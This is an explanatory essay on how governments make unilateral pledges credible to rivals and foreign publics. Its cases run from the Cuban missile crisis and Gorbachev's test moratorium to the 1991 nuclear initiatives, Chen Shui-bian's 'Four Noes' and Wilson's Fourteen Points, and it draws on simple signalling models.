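In a letter to Khrushchev on 27 October 1962, Kennedy offered assurances against an invasion of Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from the island under United Nations supervision. Cuba refused to admit inspectors, and Washington and Moscow never turned the exchange into a treaty. The pledge nevertheless outlasted both leaders and several American administrations that were hostile to Cuba. Ronald Reagan, for example, invaded Grenada in 1983 but did not invade Cuba.

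The pledge may also have helped end the missile crisis. In the conclusion to his book, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly argues that it mattered more than Kennedy's secret offer to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Two historians who worked in the Russian archives found that Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's letter without the trade. Pauly acknowledges that most scholars don't share his view.

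Later presidents may have kept the pledge for different reasons than those that led the Soviet Union to accept it. One possible reason is that the United States was getting something in return every year. If it had invaded Cuba, Moscow could have responded elsewhere, and if it had only renounced the pledge, Moscow could have tried to send the missiles back. Soviet nuclear forces also grew over the next two decades, so the balance of power did not shift in a way that made an invasion safer.

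The pledge was also narrow. It ruled out an invasion, which nobody could hide, but allowed the United States to keep its trade embargo. A president who wanted to hurt the Cuban government could do so without breaking the pledge.

A third possibility is that presidents had little desire to invade anyway. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 offers a rough test, because Cuba lost its protector and Moscow could no longer threaten to return the missiles. If fear of the Soviet response had been the main restraint, an invasion should have become more likely in the 1990s, but none came. Presidents hostile to Cuba took office more than once after the crisis, but few, if any, stood to gain much from conquering and occupying the island, so the pledge probably never faced a serious test.

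## What a rival can see of a pledge being kept

Moscow needed no inspectors to know that the United States was keeping its pledge not to invade Cuba, because nobody could hide an invasion. Other pledges are harder to check, depending on what the sender has promised:

- A rival can watch a sender keep some pledges, such as a promise to pull tanks back from a border.
- Sometimes a breach would be obvious, but only once it happened. A government that has promised never to use nuclear weapons first looks the same from outside until it fires one, whether or not it means to keep its word.
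- Sometimes a breach could stay hidden for years. A government that has promised not to make biological weapons could make them in what looks like a vaccine factory.

In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Bidgood and Revill (2026) examined three voluntary pledges. They point out that such pledges rarely come with agreed inspections, so the rival has to rely on its own satellites and sensors. The side that made the pledge can also volunteer evidence of compliance, which they call demonstrative verification.

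### Small steps in plain view

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to reduce tension through actions that both could see. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of conciliatory steps and carries out each one on schedule. It invites the rival to reciprocate but doesn't insist, and it continues for a while even without a response. Each step has to be easy to check, and small enough that the first side could still defend itself if the rival took advantage. Later steps can be larger if the rival responds well, but if the rival exploits a step, the first side resists only as much as necessary.

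Osgood recommends steps that carry little risk, but in Kydd's model an aggressive government would take such steps too, so a single step does little to reassure a rival. A long series may reassure more, since small steps can add up to a concession an aggressor would not make.

President Kennedy pledged in a speech on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union could check this from its own territory, because such explosions spread radioactive debris around the world. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Underground tests were the hardest to detect from a distance, and the governments had failed to agree on inspections for them.

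The pause probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three governments would soon hold talks on a test ban in Moscow, so they were already moving towards a treaty. Both superpowers had also finished large series of atmospheric tests the year before, so neither gave up much by pausing.

### Gorbachev stops testing

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985. He promised to pause testing until 1 January, and for longer if the United States also stopped. It did not stop, but he renewed the pledge several times and kept it until the Americans tested again in February 1987. According to Bidgood and Revill, the United States carried out more than 20 tests during those 19 months.

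The US government had good evidence that the Soviet pause in testing was real. Distant seismographs can detect all but fairly small underground explosions, and in 1986 the Soviet authorities let American scientists set up instruments near the main test site in Kazakhstan.

American officials doubted that the pause showed good intentions. Some believed that the Soviet Union had rushed through unusually many tests just before the pause began. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", and that a joint halt would stop the United States from catching up. Officials also remembered that Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later.

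If the Soviet Union had finished its tests, the first few months of the pause revealed very little, because an aggressive government would have stopped as readily as a restrained one. The later months were more informative, because the Americans kept testing and the Soviet Union was presumably giving up more and more. If every restrained government but only four in ten aggressive ones would have held back for all 19 months, the receiver's estimate of the probability that the Soviet government was aggressive would have fallen from 35% to about 18%. The political scientist Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill quote, thinks that Soviet persistence "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion".

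But even a trusting American government might have kept testing. The United States was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, and in December 1985 Reagan concluded that it would have to test for as long as it relied on them. His administration also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, its missile defence programme. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit gives this suspicion some support, because it described how limits on testing could constrain American work on directed-energy weapons. So Gorbachev may have had a selfish reason for making the pledge, even though he kept it.

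The way Gorbachev announced his pledge did not help. He wrote to Reagan privately on 28 July and announced it publicly the next day. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, called this typical Soviet procedure "when no agreement is expected". Before the announcement, Washington hurried to publicise its own offer, an invitation for Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

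Bidgood and Revill credit the moratorium with reviving discussion of test limits. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 the two sides measured explosions together at each other's test sites. Two older treaties limiting the size of tests came into force in 1990, after the two governments agreed how to verify them. It is not clear how much of this would have happened anyway, since Reagan proposed in September 1984, almost a year before the moratorium, that the two countries exchange visits to test sites.

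### Gorbachev withdraws tanks

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whether or not anyone else did the same. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. He also said he would remove assault troops and river-crossing equipment from those countries.

The last promise resembles the scrapping of landing craft in the earlier example. An army planning to invade West Germany would badly need river-crossing equipment, which it could do without if it only wanted to defend its own side of a river. Western satellites could follow the withdrawals, and journalists watched tanks leave by train in 1989.

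Moscow was also short of money, so it may have had to shrink its army whatever its intentions. But a rival is safer once a tank division is gone, even if it doesn't know why. The reductions were also part of a wider change. Bidgood and Revill cite a 1991 report in which the American Defense Department put cuts to Soviet equipment for regional wars at nearly 30%.

The fall of Communist governments across eastern Europe in 1989 tested Soviet restraint more severely. Soviet troops were still stationed in several of the countries but did not intervene. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

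### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The largest reductions governments have made through non-binding pledges began three years later. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed within days, but while it lasted American officials were not sure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. They worried most about tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range kind meant for battlefields and ships, because these were small, easy to move and widely dispersed in a country that was breaking up.

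On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove tactical weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He also took bombers off alert and cancelled several new missiles. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but said he would go ahead regardless.

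Gorbachev answered within eight days. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) describes how an American delegation arrived in Moscow on 5 October to argue for a positive response, and Soviet officials handed its leader the text of the speech that Gorbachev would give that evening. Gorbachev promised to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles. He also promised to move tactical weapons from ships and submarines, and the warheads of air-defence missiles, into "central storage", and to destroy some of both. In January 1992 Bush announced further cuts, to long-range weapons, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, replied with more specific promises.

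By Koch's figures, the United States withdrew about 1,000 nuclear artillery shells and 700 missile warheads from Europe, and destroyed them along with another 400 kept at home. It also destroyed about half of its tactical naval weapons. Its total nuclear stockpile fell from 21,392 weapons at the end of 1990 to 10,979 at the end of 1994. Koch attributes most of this reduction to the initiatives.

Nobody knows how many tactical weapons the two countries withdrew from service in total. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* puts the number at perhaps 17,000, whereas Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* counts at least 25,000. The figures differ mainly because Moscow never published how many it had to begin with. Corin cites estimates by the researcher Joshua Handler that the American tactical arsenal shrank from 7,165 to 1,670 between 1991 and 2001, while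 the Soviet and then Russian one shrank from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. On these estimates, the total reduction could be from about 16,900 to 23,600.

### Did Russia keep its side?

Neither government had promised to let the other inspect anything. They exchanged detailed progress reports at first, but Koch writes that Russia's became less and less informative and the exchange eventually ended. From 1997 Russia and NATO shared figures on the percentage of weapons they had cut, until the Kosovo war ended this exchange in 1999.

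The two sides also understood "central storage" differently. Many Americans took it to mean depots far from the ships and aircraft that could use the weapons. Russia meant any depot run by the Defence Ministry's nuclear department, including depots at naval bases. Russia could therefore keep the pledge, as it understood it, while storing warheads close to its submarines. The department's head, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said in 2007 that Russia could put the weapons back on ships "if necessary". The American pledge also allowed for redeployment, because it applied only in "normal circumstances", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

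Russia's public statements were inconsistent. In 2000 it told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it had "fully and consistently implemented" its promises. In 2004 it said the work was "almost complete", then announced six months later that it no longer considered itself bound by them. Its foreign ministry called the promises a gesture of goodwill, but in 2018 it said they "remain fully relevant".

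The clearest Russian account came from Verkhovtsev in 2007. The table compares his claims, as reported by the Arms Control Association and by Sokov and Potter, with what Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised.

| Tactical nuclear weapons | What Russia promised to destroy | What Russia claimed in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | All | All destroyed |
| Air-defence missiles | Half | Cut by 60% |
| Air force | Half | Cut by 50% |
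| Navy | A third | Cut by 30% on nuclear submarines |

The claims match the promises closely, but percentages don't mean much without the starting numbers. Russia also said it had cut its tactical arsenal by 75% overall. That would leave 3,000 weapons if it began with 12,000, the Arms Control Association's lowest estimate, or about 5,400 if it began with 21,700.

Such figures can be confusing even when they come from the more open country. The United States released far more information than Russia did, yet according to Corin, it promised to eliminate its whole stock of 850 Lance missile warheads and then recorded dismantling 1,170.

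In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not said publicly what had become of several types of weapon. The department was accusing Russia of silence more than proving that it had cheated, and the Arms Control Association notes that the complaint does not appear in the department's 2017 report on compliance. Sokov and Potter think that Russia most likely finished doing what it had pledged two or three years after declaring that it was no longer bound. If so, a rival that relied on the declaration would have been too pessimistic about what Russia was doing.

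### Why the initiatives worked without inspectors

Both governments were promising things they mostly wanted to do anyway. American commanders thought that accurate conventional weapons could do much of the job of nuclear artillery, and the Senate had already voted against funding several of the missiles that Bush cancelled. Moscow worried about losing control of its weapons. Sokov and Potter describe a failed attempt by an opposition movement in Azerbaijan to seize some. A Soviet official also estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles.

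Some of what Gorbachev offered was hardly a concession. He took Soviet bombers off alert, although they had not routinely been on alert. He retired three submarines, but Koch notes that the Soviet Union would have had to scrap them under START, the treaty on long-range weapons signed that July. The Russian politician Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that the tactical weapons would have become obsolete and been retired anyway.

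The pledges were therefore weak evidence of good intentions, but this mattered less than it would have in an arms race. Bush was prepared to make his cuts even if Moscow did nothing, so he had little to lose from a broken Soviet promise. Suppose the receiver in the running example would lose 25 instead of 100 by trusting an aggressive sender, and would still lose 20 by hedging. It should then trust unless the chance of aggression is above 80%, so at 35% it should trust even without a pledge. All the American participants Koch interviewed for an earlier study considered the initiatives a success. They saw incomplete Russian cuts as much better than none.

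The Soviet side was more suspicious at first. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior officials doubted the American offer was genuine, and that Gorbachev had to persuade them.

The promise to destroy weapons may also have reassured governments other than the two that exchanged it. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine still had Soviet tactical weapons on their territory. Koch suggests that they would have been reluctant to hand over weapons that would simply enlarge Russia's arsenal, and more willing if Russia was going to destroy them. All three had agreed to return the weapons by 1 July 1992 and met the deadline.

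The United States and Russia both later changed their minds about whether they wanted a binding treaty. In 1991 Gorbachev proposed one that would cover tactical weapons and include verification, but the United States was not ready to negotiate it. By 2010 the Senate was demanding verifiable limits on these weapons, while Russia would not discuss them until American ones left Europe. Informal pledges had let both countries act quickly in a crisis, but nobody managed to turn them into a treaty while relations were still good.

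### Promises never to strike first

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964 and declared the same day that it would never be the first to use one. It has repeated the pledge ever since and kept it for more than sixty years. This record gives a rival very little evidence about whether China would keep the pledge in a war it was losing, because an aggressive government would almost certainly have the same record as a restrained one. The United States, Britain and France have made no such promise, and none of them has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 either.

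A year without nuclear tests is better evidence of restraint, because an aggressive government may well want to test a new warhead in peacetime. India and Pakistan have each observed a testing moratorium since 1998, through repeated crises and without a treaty. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Rabia Akhtar suggests that such restraint has mainly gained time and provided "pockets of predictability", and may never lead to an agreement.

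A rival that wants to judge a no-first-use pledge has to look at the nuclear forces of the country that made it. For decades China had a small arsenal and apparently stored most of its warheads away from its missiles. It could have retaliated with such a force, but would have struggled to disarm the United States in a surprise attack. As the arsenal grows and more of it becomes ready to fire, it reassures the United States less, even if China's pledge is as sincere as before.

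The wording also leaves gaps. Tong Zhao, in the same annex, recommends asking China what its proposal for a wider no-first-use agreement would cover, rather than dismissing it. He would ask whether it would forbid threats to use nuclear weapons first, and whether a warning shot in a crisis would count as use. He also wants China to address the fear that an American promise would make it easier for China to attack American allies with conventional forces. The answers would make a breach easier to recognise, though they would not prove that China meant what it said.

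The Soviet Union made its own no-first-use pledge in June 1982, in a message from Leonid Brezhnev to the United Nations. NATO governments gave it little weight and did not make the same pledge. Western planners expected to be outnumbered in a conventional war in Europe, and Corin explains that American tactical nuclear weapons were meant to offset this. A side that expected to win without nuclear weapons could promise not to use them first without giving up much.

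After German reunification in 1990, researchers gained access to East German military files. They found plans and exercises, some from after the 1982 pledge, in which Warsaw Pact forces used nuclear weapons early in a war. Many in the West concluded that the pledge had been propaganda. The files do weaken the pledge's credibility, because they show that first use remained part of military training. But they can't establish what Brezhnev or Gorbachev would have decided in a war. Armies rehearse many things that their leaders may never order, and some of the exercises presented the strikes as a response to a NATO attack or an attempt to forestall one.

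Russia formally dropped the pledge in its 1993 military doctrine, when its conventional forces had become much weaker. This fits the suspicion that Moscow had made the promise when it required little sacrifice, though it doesn't prove that the promise was insincere at the time.

### Weapons that nobody can see

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He was giving up little, since his scientific advisers had told him the weapons were slow, unreliable and of little use on a battlefield, and he had a huge nuclear arsenal. Nixon was also under pressure at home and abroad over the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

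Since the weapons had so little military value, the United States had little reason to break the pledge, and it tried to show that it was complying. Work on destroying the stocks and converting the laboratories began in July 1971 and received wide coverage. The United States also invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted laboratory, and he accepted.

This did not convince the Soviet military. Bidgood and Revill cite an interview with Sergei Rogov, a Russian expert on the United States, which suggests that Soviet officers would not have believed the Americans whatever they did to prove it. Some Russian scholars still maintain that American work on biological weapons continued after 1969.

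The officers may have been stubborn, but the evidence was also weaker than it looked. A tour that shows one laboratory has stopped making weapons can't rule out that another has started. Suppose nine in ten aggressive governments would move the work elsewhere before inviting visitors, and the visitors would catch the rest. A tour that found nothing would then lower the receiver's estimate of the chance that the government is aggressive only from 35% to about 33%.

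Time reassures a rival very slowly when breaches are this hard to find. In the earlier example of an aggressive sender that cheats in 40% of rounds, a receiver that noticed only one breach in ten would need nineteen clean rounds, instead of two, before it could stop hedging.

American diplomats achieved more than the tours did. By August 1970 they saw signs that Moscow was willing to discuss biological weapons separately from chemical ones, as Washington wanted. A year later the two governments put forward identical drafts of a treaty banning biological weapons. The treaty, which included no inspections, opened for signature in 1972.

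The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it was run through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. They learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

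The Soviet military did not believe the American pledge, which was true, and Western governments could not reliably detect that the Soviet pledge was false. The Soviet promise was legally binding, but that did not help because nobody could see whether Moscow was keeping it. Soviet leaders may have built the weapons because they thought the Americans were cheating, because they wanted an advantage, or for both reasons. The United States could tolerate the risk because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but a government without such a deterrent would have been in much greater danger.

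A sender might do better to reveal something harder to fake than a laboratory tour. Christopher Park, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's annex, suggests publishing military doctrine and training material. An army that planned to use biological weapons on a large scale would have to train for it, so evidence that it does not would be somewhat reassuring. Park accepts that openness could not rule out every kind of programme. Showing more can even increase suspicion in biology, because the same equipment can be used to make medicines and weapons.

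### What the UNIDIR study recommends

Bidgood and Revill draw eight lessons from the test moratorium, the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives and Nixon's renunciation. Governments often act alone because a problem is urgent or an agreement is out of reach, and not just to promote disarmament. Rivals find it hard to believe that these governments are sincere, and the way a government announces a pledge can add to the doubt. Results tend to be delayed and indirect. Pledges seem to work better when both sides have finished building up their weapons. Domestic politics, relations between the rivals and their leaders' personalities also affect the outcome.

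They advise a government to talk to the rival privately before going public, and to choose steps that are hard to reverse and require enough sacrifice to show real interest. The government should also state exactly what its pledge covers and show that it is keeping the pledge, even if the rival neither responds nor believes it.

Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three cases involving the same two countries can't establish general rules. Some of this advice is better supported than the rest. The confusion over "central storage" is a good argument for precise wording. The case for private notice is weaker. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan a day before announcing his moratorium, while Bush gave Gorbachev only a few hours' warning in 1991. Bush did explain his plan by telephone, but he and Gorbachev also knew each other well by then, and Bidgood and Revill say they can't tell which of these made the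 difference.

The cases also give little support to the advice to choose steps that require sacrifice. The initiatives of 1991 brought the fastest response, and they saved both governments money. The test moratorium probably required a greater sacrifice, at least in its later months, and the Americans never matched it. Signalling theory gives good reasons to prefer steps that require sacrifice, but in these cases whether the rival wanted to do the same thing anyway seems to have mattered more.

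The cases also offer little hope to governments that deeply distrust each other. Bidgood and Revill conclude that rivals need "a fair amount of trust and mutual respect" before they can read such signals correctly. They expect few responses to nuclear pledges for now, because the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them. They see better prospects in space and biology.

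A rival may not respond well to a pledge even if it can see whether the pledge is kept. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles. Other countries can track the debris from such a test, so a breach would be hard to hide. Russia and China still reacted negatively, although 54 companies in 17 countries endorsed the commitment. Zhao thinks a government outside the rivalry might have had more success with the same proposal.

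### Russian pledges after the treaties

In February 2019, as the United States began to withdraw from a treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region unless American ones appeared there first. The United States and its allies largely ignored the promise, since they accused Russia of having already deployed a missile that broke the treaty. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst writing in Bidgood and Revill's annex, argues that Russia made no deployment "of any meaningful scale" before mid-2025 and that the pledge somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. He concedes that Russia may simply have been unable to build many of the missiles.

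Russia announced the end of that moratorium in August 2025. Seven weeks later President Vladimir Putin offered another pledge, to keep observing the limits of New START for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026 if the United States did the same. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads.

In March 2026, a month after the treaty expired, Stefanovich wrote that both governments seemed to be "somewhat informally observing" its limits. He saw a chance to extend the arrangement, despite calls in Washington for a larger arsenal to match China's growing one. Even if both countries stay within the limits for the full year, the offer lasts only until February 2027.

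Each side can only partly check whether the other is keeping to the limits. It can count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers from satellite images, and building more takes years. But the images don't show how many warheads a missile carries, and both countries have missiles with room for more. Inspectors used to check this under the treaty, but the visits stopped in 2020 and never resumed. Either country could therefore exceed the warhead limit without adding missiles, and the other might not find out for some time.

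## Speaking to a rival's people and to its leaders

A defence ministry can count a rival's missile silos from satellite images, but most citizens can't. Their own government may also keep them from hearing a foreign government's promises. Governments address a rival's people anyway, usually because they are at war or can't reach an agreement with its leaders.

If a rival's people believe a pledge, voters or strikers may press their leaders to make peace, and soldiers may desert or surrender. Leaders who already disagree may split, because one faction can now argue that the enemy's terms are tolerable or that the public won't fight on.

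Suppose a promise gets past the censors to 40% of the population, 25% of those people believe it, and 10% of the believers are able and willing to act. Then only 1% of the population acts. Censorship lowers the first number, suspicion of propaganda lowers the second, and repression lowers the third. An army that lost 1% of its soldiers every week would soon be in trouble, but if 1% of a city's workers went on strike, the police could arrest them.

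Leaders also hear what a rival tells their people, and it may alarm them. "We have no quarrel with your people" implies a quarrel with the government. If the rival promises a better peace once the rulers are gone, the rulers have more reason to fight on.

### One statement, two listeners

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who addresses two listeners at once. The speaker knows which of two situations is true, while the listeners know only the odds. Each listener then chooses between two actions and wants her choice to fit the true situation. Talking does not itself change the speaker's payoff, which is the sum of what he gets from each listener's choice.

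Let v₁ be what the speaker gains if the first listener believes the truth rather than the lie in situation 1, and v₂ the same gain in situation 2. Let w₁ and w₂ be the gains with the second listener. A negative number means that the speaker would rather be misunderstood. An honest message is credible in these settings:

- in private with the first listener, if v₁ and v₂ are both at least 0
- in private with the second listener, if w₁ and w₂ are both at least 0
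- in public, if v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are both at least 0

In the table, the speaker is a government that may be restrained or aggressive, and its listeners are a rival and the government's own supporters. Each cell lists the gain from honesty first for a restrained government, then for an aggressive one.

| | With the rival | With supporters | With both | Where honest talk is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
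| One-sided discipline | 3 / −4 | 1 / 6 | 4 / 2 | In public, or with supporters alone |
| Mutual discipline | 3 / −4 | −1 / 6 | 2 / 2 | Only in public |
| Subversion | 3 / 1 | −5 / 6 | −2 / 7 | Only with the rival in private |
| No communication | 3 / −4 | −1 / 2 | 2 / −2 | Nowhere |

In the second row, an aggressive government would like to fool its rival with a promise of restraint, but it would lose more if its militant supporters believed the promise too. It therefore won't make one in public, so the rival can believe a government that does. In the third row, the supporters are so hostile to compromise that even a restrained government won't publicly admit to restraint. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of summit meetings, which might become "vacuous posturing" if every statement were public.

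If telling the whole truth benefits a speaker with each listener separately, it must also benefit the speaker with both together, because the gains add up. The same need not hold for telling part of the truth. With three possible situations instead of two, a speaker can reveal whether one of them is true without distinguishing between the other two. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three situations and found cases in which a speaker could inform the listeners in private but nobody could believe anything said in public. Battaglini and Makarov's laboratory study, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed communication between the speaker and the first.

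A speaker may also prefer to stay vague even when listeners would believe the truth. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If each thinks her chances are about even, and that is enough to make her stay, the boss can keep both by revealing nothing. The one passed over would leave if she knew. A government might stay vague for the same reason if its rival and its hardliners were both giving it the benefit of the doubt.

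### Chen Shui-bian's "Four Noes"

In March 2000 Taiwan elected Chen Shui-bian president. China claims the island and had threatened to use force if it declared independence. Chen's party charter demanded independence, as Tkacik pointed out in *Taiwan's Presidential Inauguration Democracy Rules* on the eve of the inauguration.

Chen addressed both audiences in his inaugural speech, *Taiwan Stands Up* (2000). He pledged not to, during his term, declare independence, change the country's official name, write a "state-to-state" description of relations with China into the constitution or promote a referendum on independence or unification. He also said there was "no question of abolishing" the National Unification Council and its guidelines, which earlier governments had set up to prepare for eventual unification. The speech also praised Taiwanese voters for defying intimidation and repeated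 "Taiwan stands up".

The pledge would have been strong evidence of restraint if a president planning independence would have refused to make it. Chen's most committed supporters wanted independence, so disowning that goal in front of them was presumably awkward. But he had won with only 39% of the vote, and most Taiwanese preferred to leave the island's status as it was, as did the United States, Taiwan's main protector. So even a president who secretly planned independence would have had good reason to sound restrained until his position was stronger. In terms of the model, the supporters probably weren't important enough to discipline the speaker.

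The pledge also applied only as long as the Chinese government had "no intention to use military force against Taiwan". Analysts quoted in the Taipei Times (2000) thought this condition might be meant to turn Beijing's threats back on it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Master Stroke of Taiwan's New President* noted that Chen had tied his promise to his own reading of China's intentions rather than to open aggression. China had never ruled out force, so he could have declared the pledge void at any time. The wording could therefore reassure moderate voters without convincing his supporters that he was bound by it.

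Beijing answered with a mild rebuke, according to The Irish Times' *New Taiwan leader gets mild rebuke on issue of one China*. It did not attack, but it continued to hedge by building up missiles opposite Taiwan and refusing to negotiate with Chen unless he accepted that Taiwan was part of one China.

Chen quoted the pledge again in *President Chen's Televised Statement of the Peace Referendum on March 20* (2004), while announcing a vote that Beijing disliked. At his second inauguration that May, he said that the commitments "have been honored", according to AsiaNews' *Chen will not change Taiwan's status, but will defend democracy* (2004). The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2004) called his remarks "responsible and constructive".

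In February 2006 Chen shut down the National Unification Council. His government avoided the word "abolish" and announced that the council had "ceased to function". He also argued that China's military threat had undermined the condition for the pledge. The Taipei Times (2007) reported that when he spoke in favour of independence the next year, critics accused him of breaking his word and opposition lawmakers filed sedition charges.

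Chen left office in 2008 without having declared independence or changed the country's name. Beijing would have been right to rely on those two promises but wrong to conclude that he had given up the goal of independence. His record doesn't show how much the pledge restrained him, because a declaration might have started a war, which even a president who wanted independence had reason to avoid.

### Wilson's Fourteen Points

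When President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany in April 1917, he said Americans had "no quarrel with the German people", only with the government that had taken Germany to war. On 8 January 1918 he gave Congress fourteen conditions for peace, including lower trade barriers, disarmament, a league of nations, the restoration of Belgium and an independent Poland. He said the United States did not wish to injure Germany or tell it how to govern itself. But he wanted to know whether the German negotiators spoke for the majority in parliament, which had voted for a peace without annexations, or for "the military party".

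American propagandists spread the speech through neutral newspapers, radio and leaflets. At the end of January hundreds of thousands of German workers went on strike for peace. They were also hungry, and many objected to the harsh terms their government was demanding from Russia, so the strikes are weak evidence that Wilson had persuaded them. The army took over factories and sent strikers to the front, and the strikes collapsed within about a week.

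Germany's leaders showed little interest in Wilson's terms while they thought they could win. In March they forced Russia to give up vast territories, then attacked in the west. By late September the offensive had failed, Germany's allies were collapsing, and General Erich Ludendorff told the Kaiser that the army needed an armistice at once. The foreign secretary, Paul von Hintze, proposed bringing the parliamentary parties into government, partly because Wilson might offer a democratic Germany better terms. Ludendorff also wanted those parties to take the blame for the defeat.

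The new chancellor, Prince Max of Baden, wrote to Wilson rather than to Britain or France. The main notes were:

| Date in 1918 | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Germany | Requests an armistice and accepts the Fourteen Points and Wilson's later speeches as the basis for peace talks |
| 8 October | United States | Asks whether the chancellor speaks only for the authorities who have conducted the war |
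| 14 October | United States | Demands an end to submarine attacks on passenger ships and leaves the armistice terms to Allied military advisers |
| 23 October | United States | Warns that it will demand surrender if it has to deal with Germany's "military masters" and "monarchical autocrats" |
| 5 November | United States | Reports that the Allies accept the points as the basis for peace, with two reservations |

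The third American note did the most to divide Germany's rulers. Many Germans took it to mean that the Kaiser was the obstacle to peace. The Social Democrats, who had joined the government, pressed him to abdicate. Sailors then mutinied rather than join a last attack on the British fleet, and the revolt spread from port to port. On 9 November Prince Max announced the Kaiser's abdication, and the armistice followed two days later. Wilson's words helped turn Germans against the Kaiser once their country was defeated, but had not done so while its army was still advancing.

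Germans felt betrayed by the peace treaty of June 1919, which the Allies had drafted without them. It forbade Austria to unite with Germany, although Wilson had endorsed self-determination in one of his later speeches. It also separated the mostly German city of Danzig from Germany without a vote. One of the two Allied reservations the previous November had covered compensation for damage to civilians and their property. The Allies stretched it to include soldiers' pensions, which roughly doubled the bill. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had advised the British delegation, called this a breach of the agreement under which Germany had laid down its arms.

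The Allies replied that the treaty followed the agreed terms. Wilson had promised Poland access to the sea and said that France should recover Alsace-Lorraine, so Germans could not claim to be surprised by those losses. Several disputed regions did get a vote. Many of Wilson's points were too vague to settle whether the treaty followed them. But the complaints about Austria and pensions are harder to dismiss.

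This was partly a commitment problem. Under the armistice Germany handed over thousands of guns and much of its fleet, while the British blockade continued. After that, nobody could force the Allies to keep to the November terms. Wilson wanted a milder peace than his partners did, but he could not dictate to Britain and France, and his party lost control of Congress on the day of the last note. German readers had been told what Wilson wanted but had less reason to know what terms the coalition would sign.

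Allied leaders remembered the German complaint during the Second World War. In January 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. A year later Winston Churchill told Parliament that Germany would not be able to claim again that it had surrendered because of the Fourteen Points. Making no promises protects a government from being accused of breaking them, but it also gives the enemy less reason to stop fighting.

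### What the Allies told Japan in 1945

On V-E Day, 8 May 1945, President Harry Truman tried to make unconditional surrender sound less frightening to the Japanese. He said it would end the influence of their military leaders and let soldiers return to "their families, their farms, their jobs". He also said it did not mean "the extermination or enslavement of the Japanese people", but he did not mention the emperor.

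The same day, Ellis Zacharias, an American naval intelligence officer who spoke Japanese, began broadcasting to Japan by radio. The Japanese government banned private short-wave sets, so he was speaking mainly to officials who monitored foreign radio. On 21 July he said that if Japan surrendered it would enjoy the benefits of the Atlantic Charter, the Allied declaration of 1941 that promised peoples a choice of government. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, noticed the broadcast, and four days later he cabled his ambassador in Moscow that Japan could not accept unconditional surrender but had no objection to a peace based on the Charter. This shows that a broadcast could reach a leader and interest him, though this one did not persuade him to accept the American terms.

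American officials disagreed over whether to promise Japan that its emperor could stay. In May 1945 Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Tokyo who was then running the State Department, urged Truman to say that the Japanese could keep their monarchy. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, put such a promise into his draft of an ultimatum, but James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, took it out. In a poll that May or June, a third of Americans had said they wanted the emperor executed, so a promise meant for Tokyo would also have angered many people at home.

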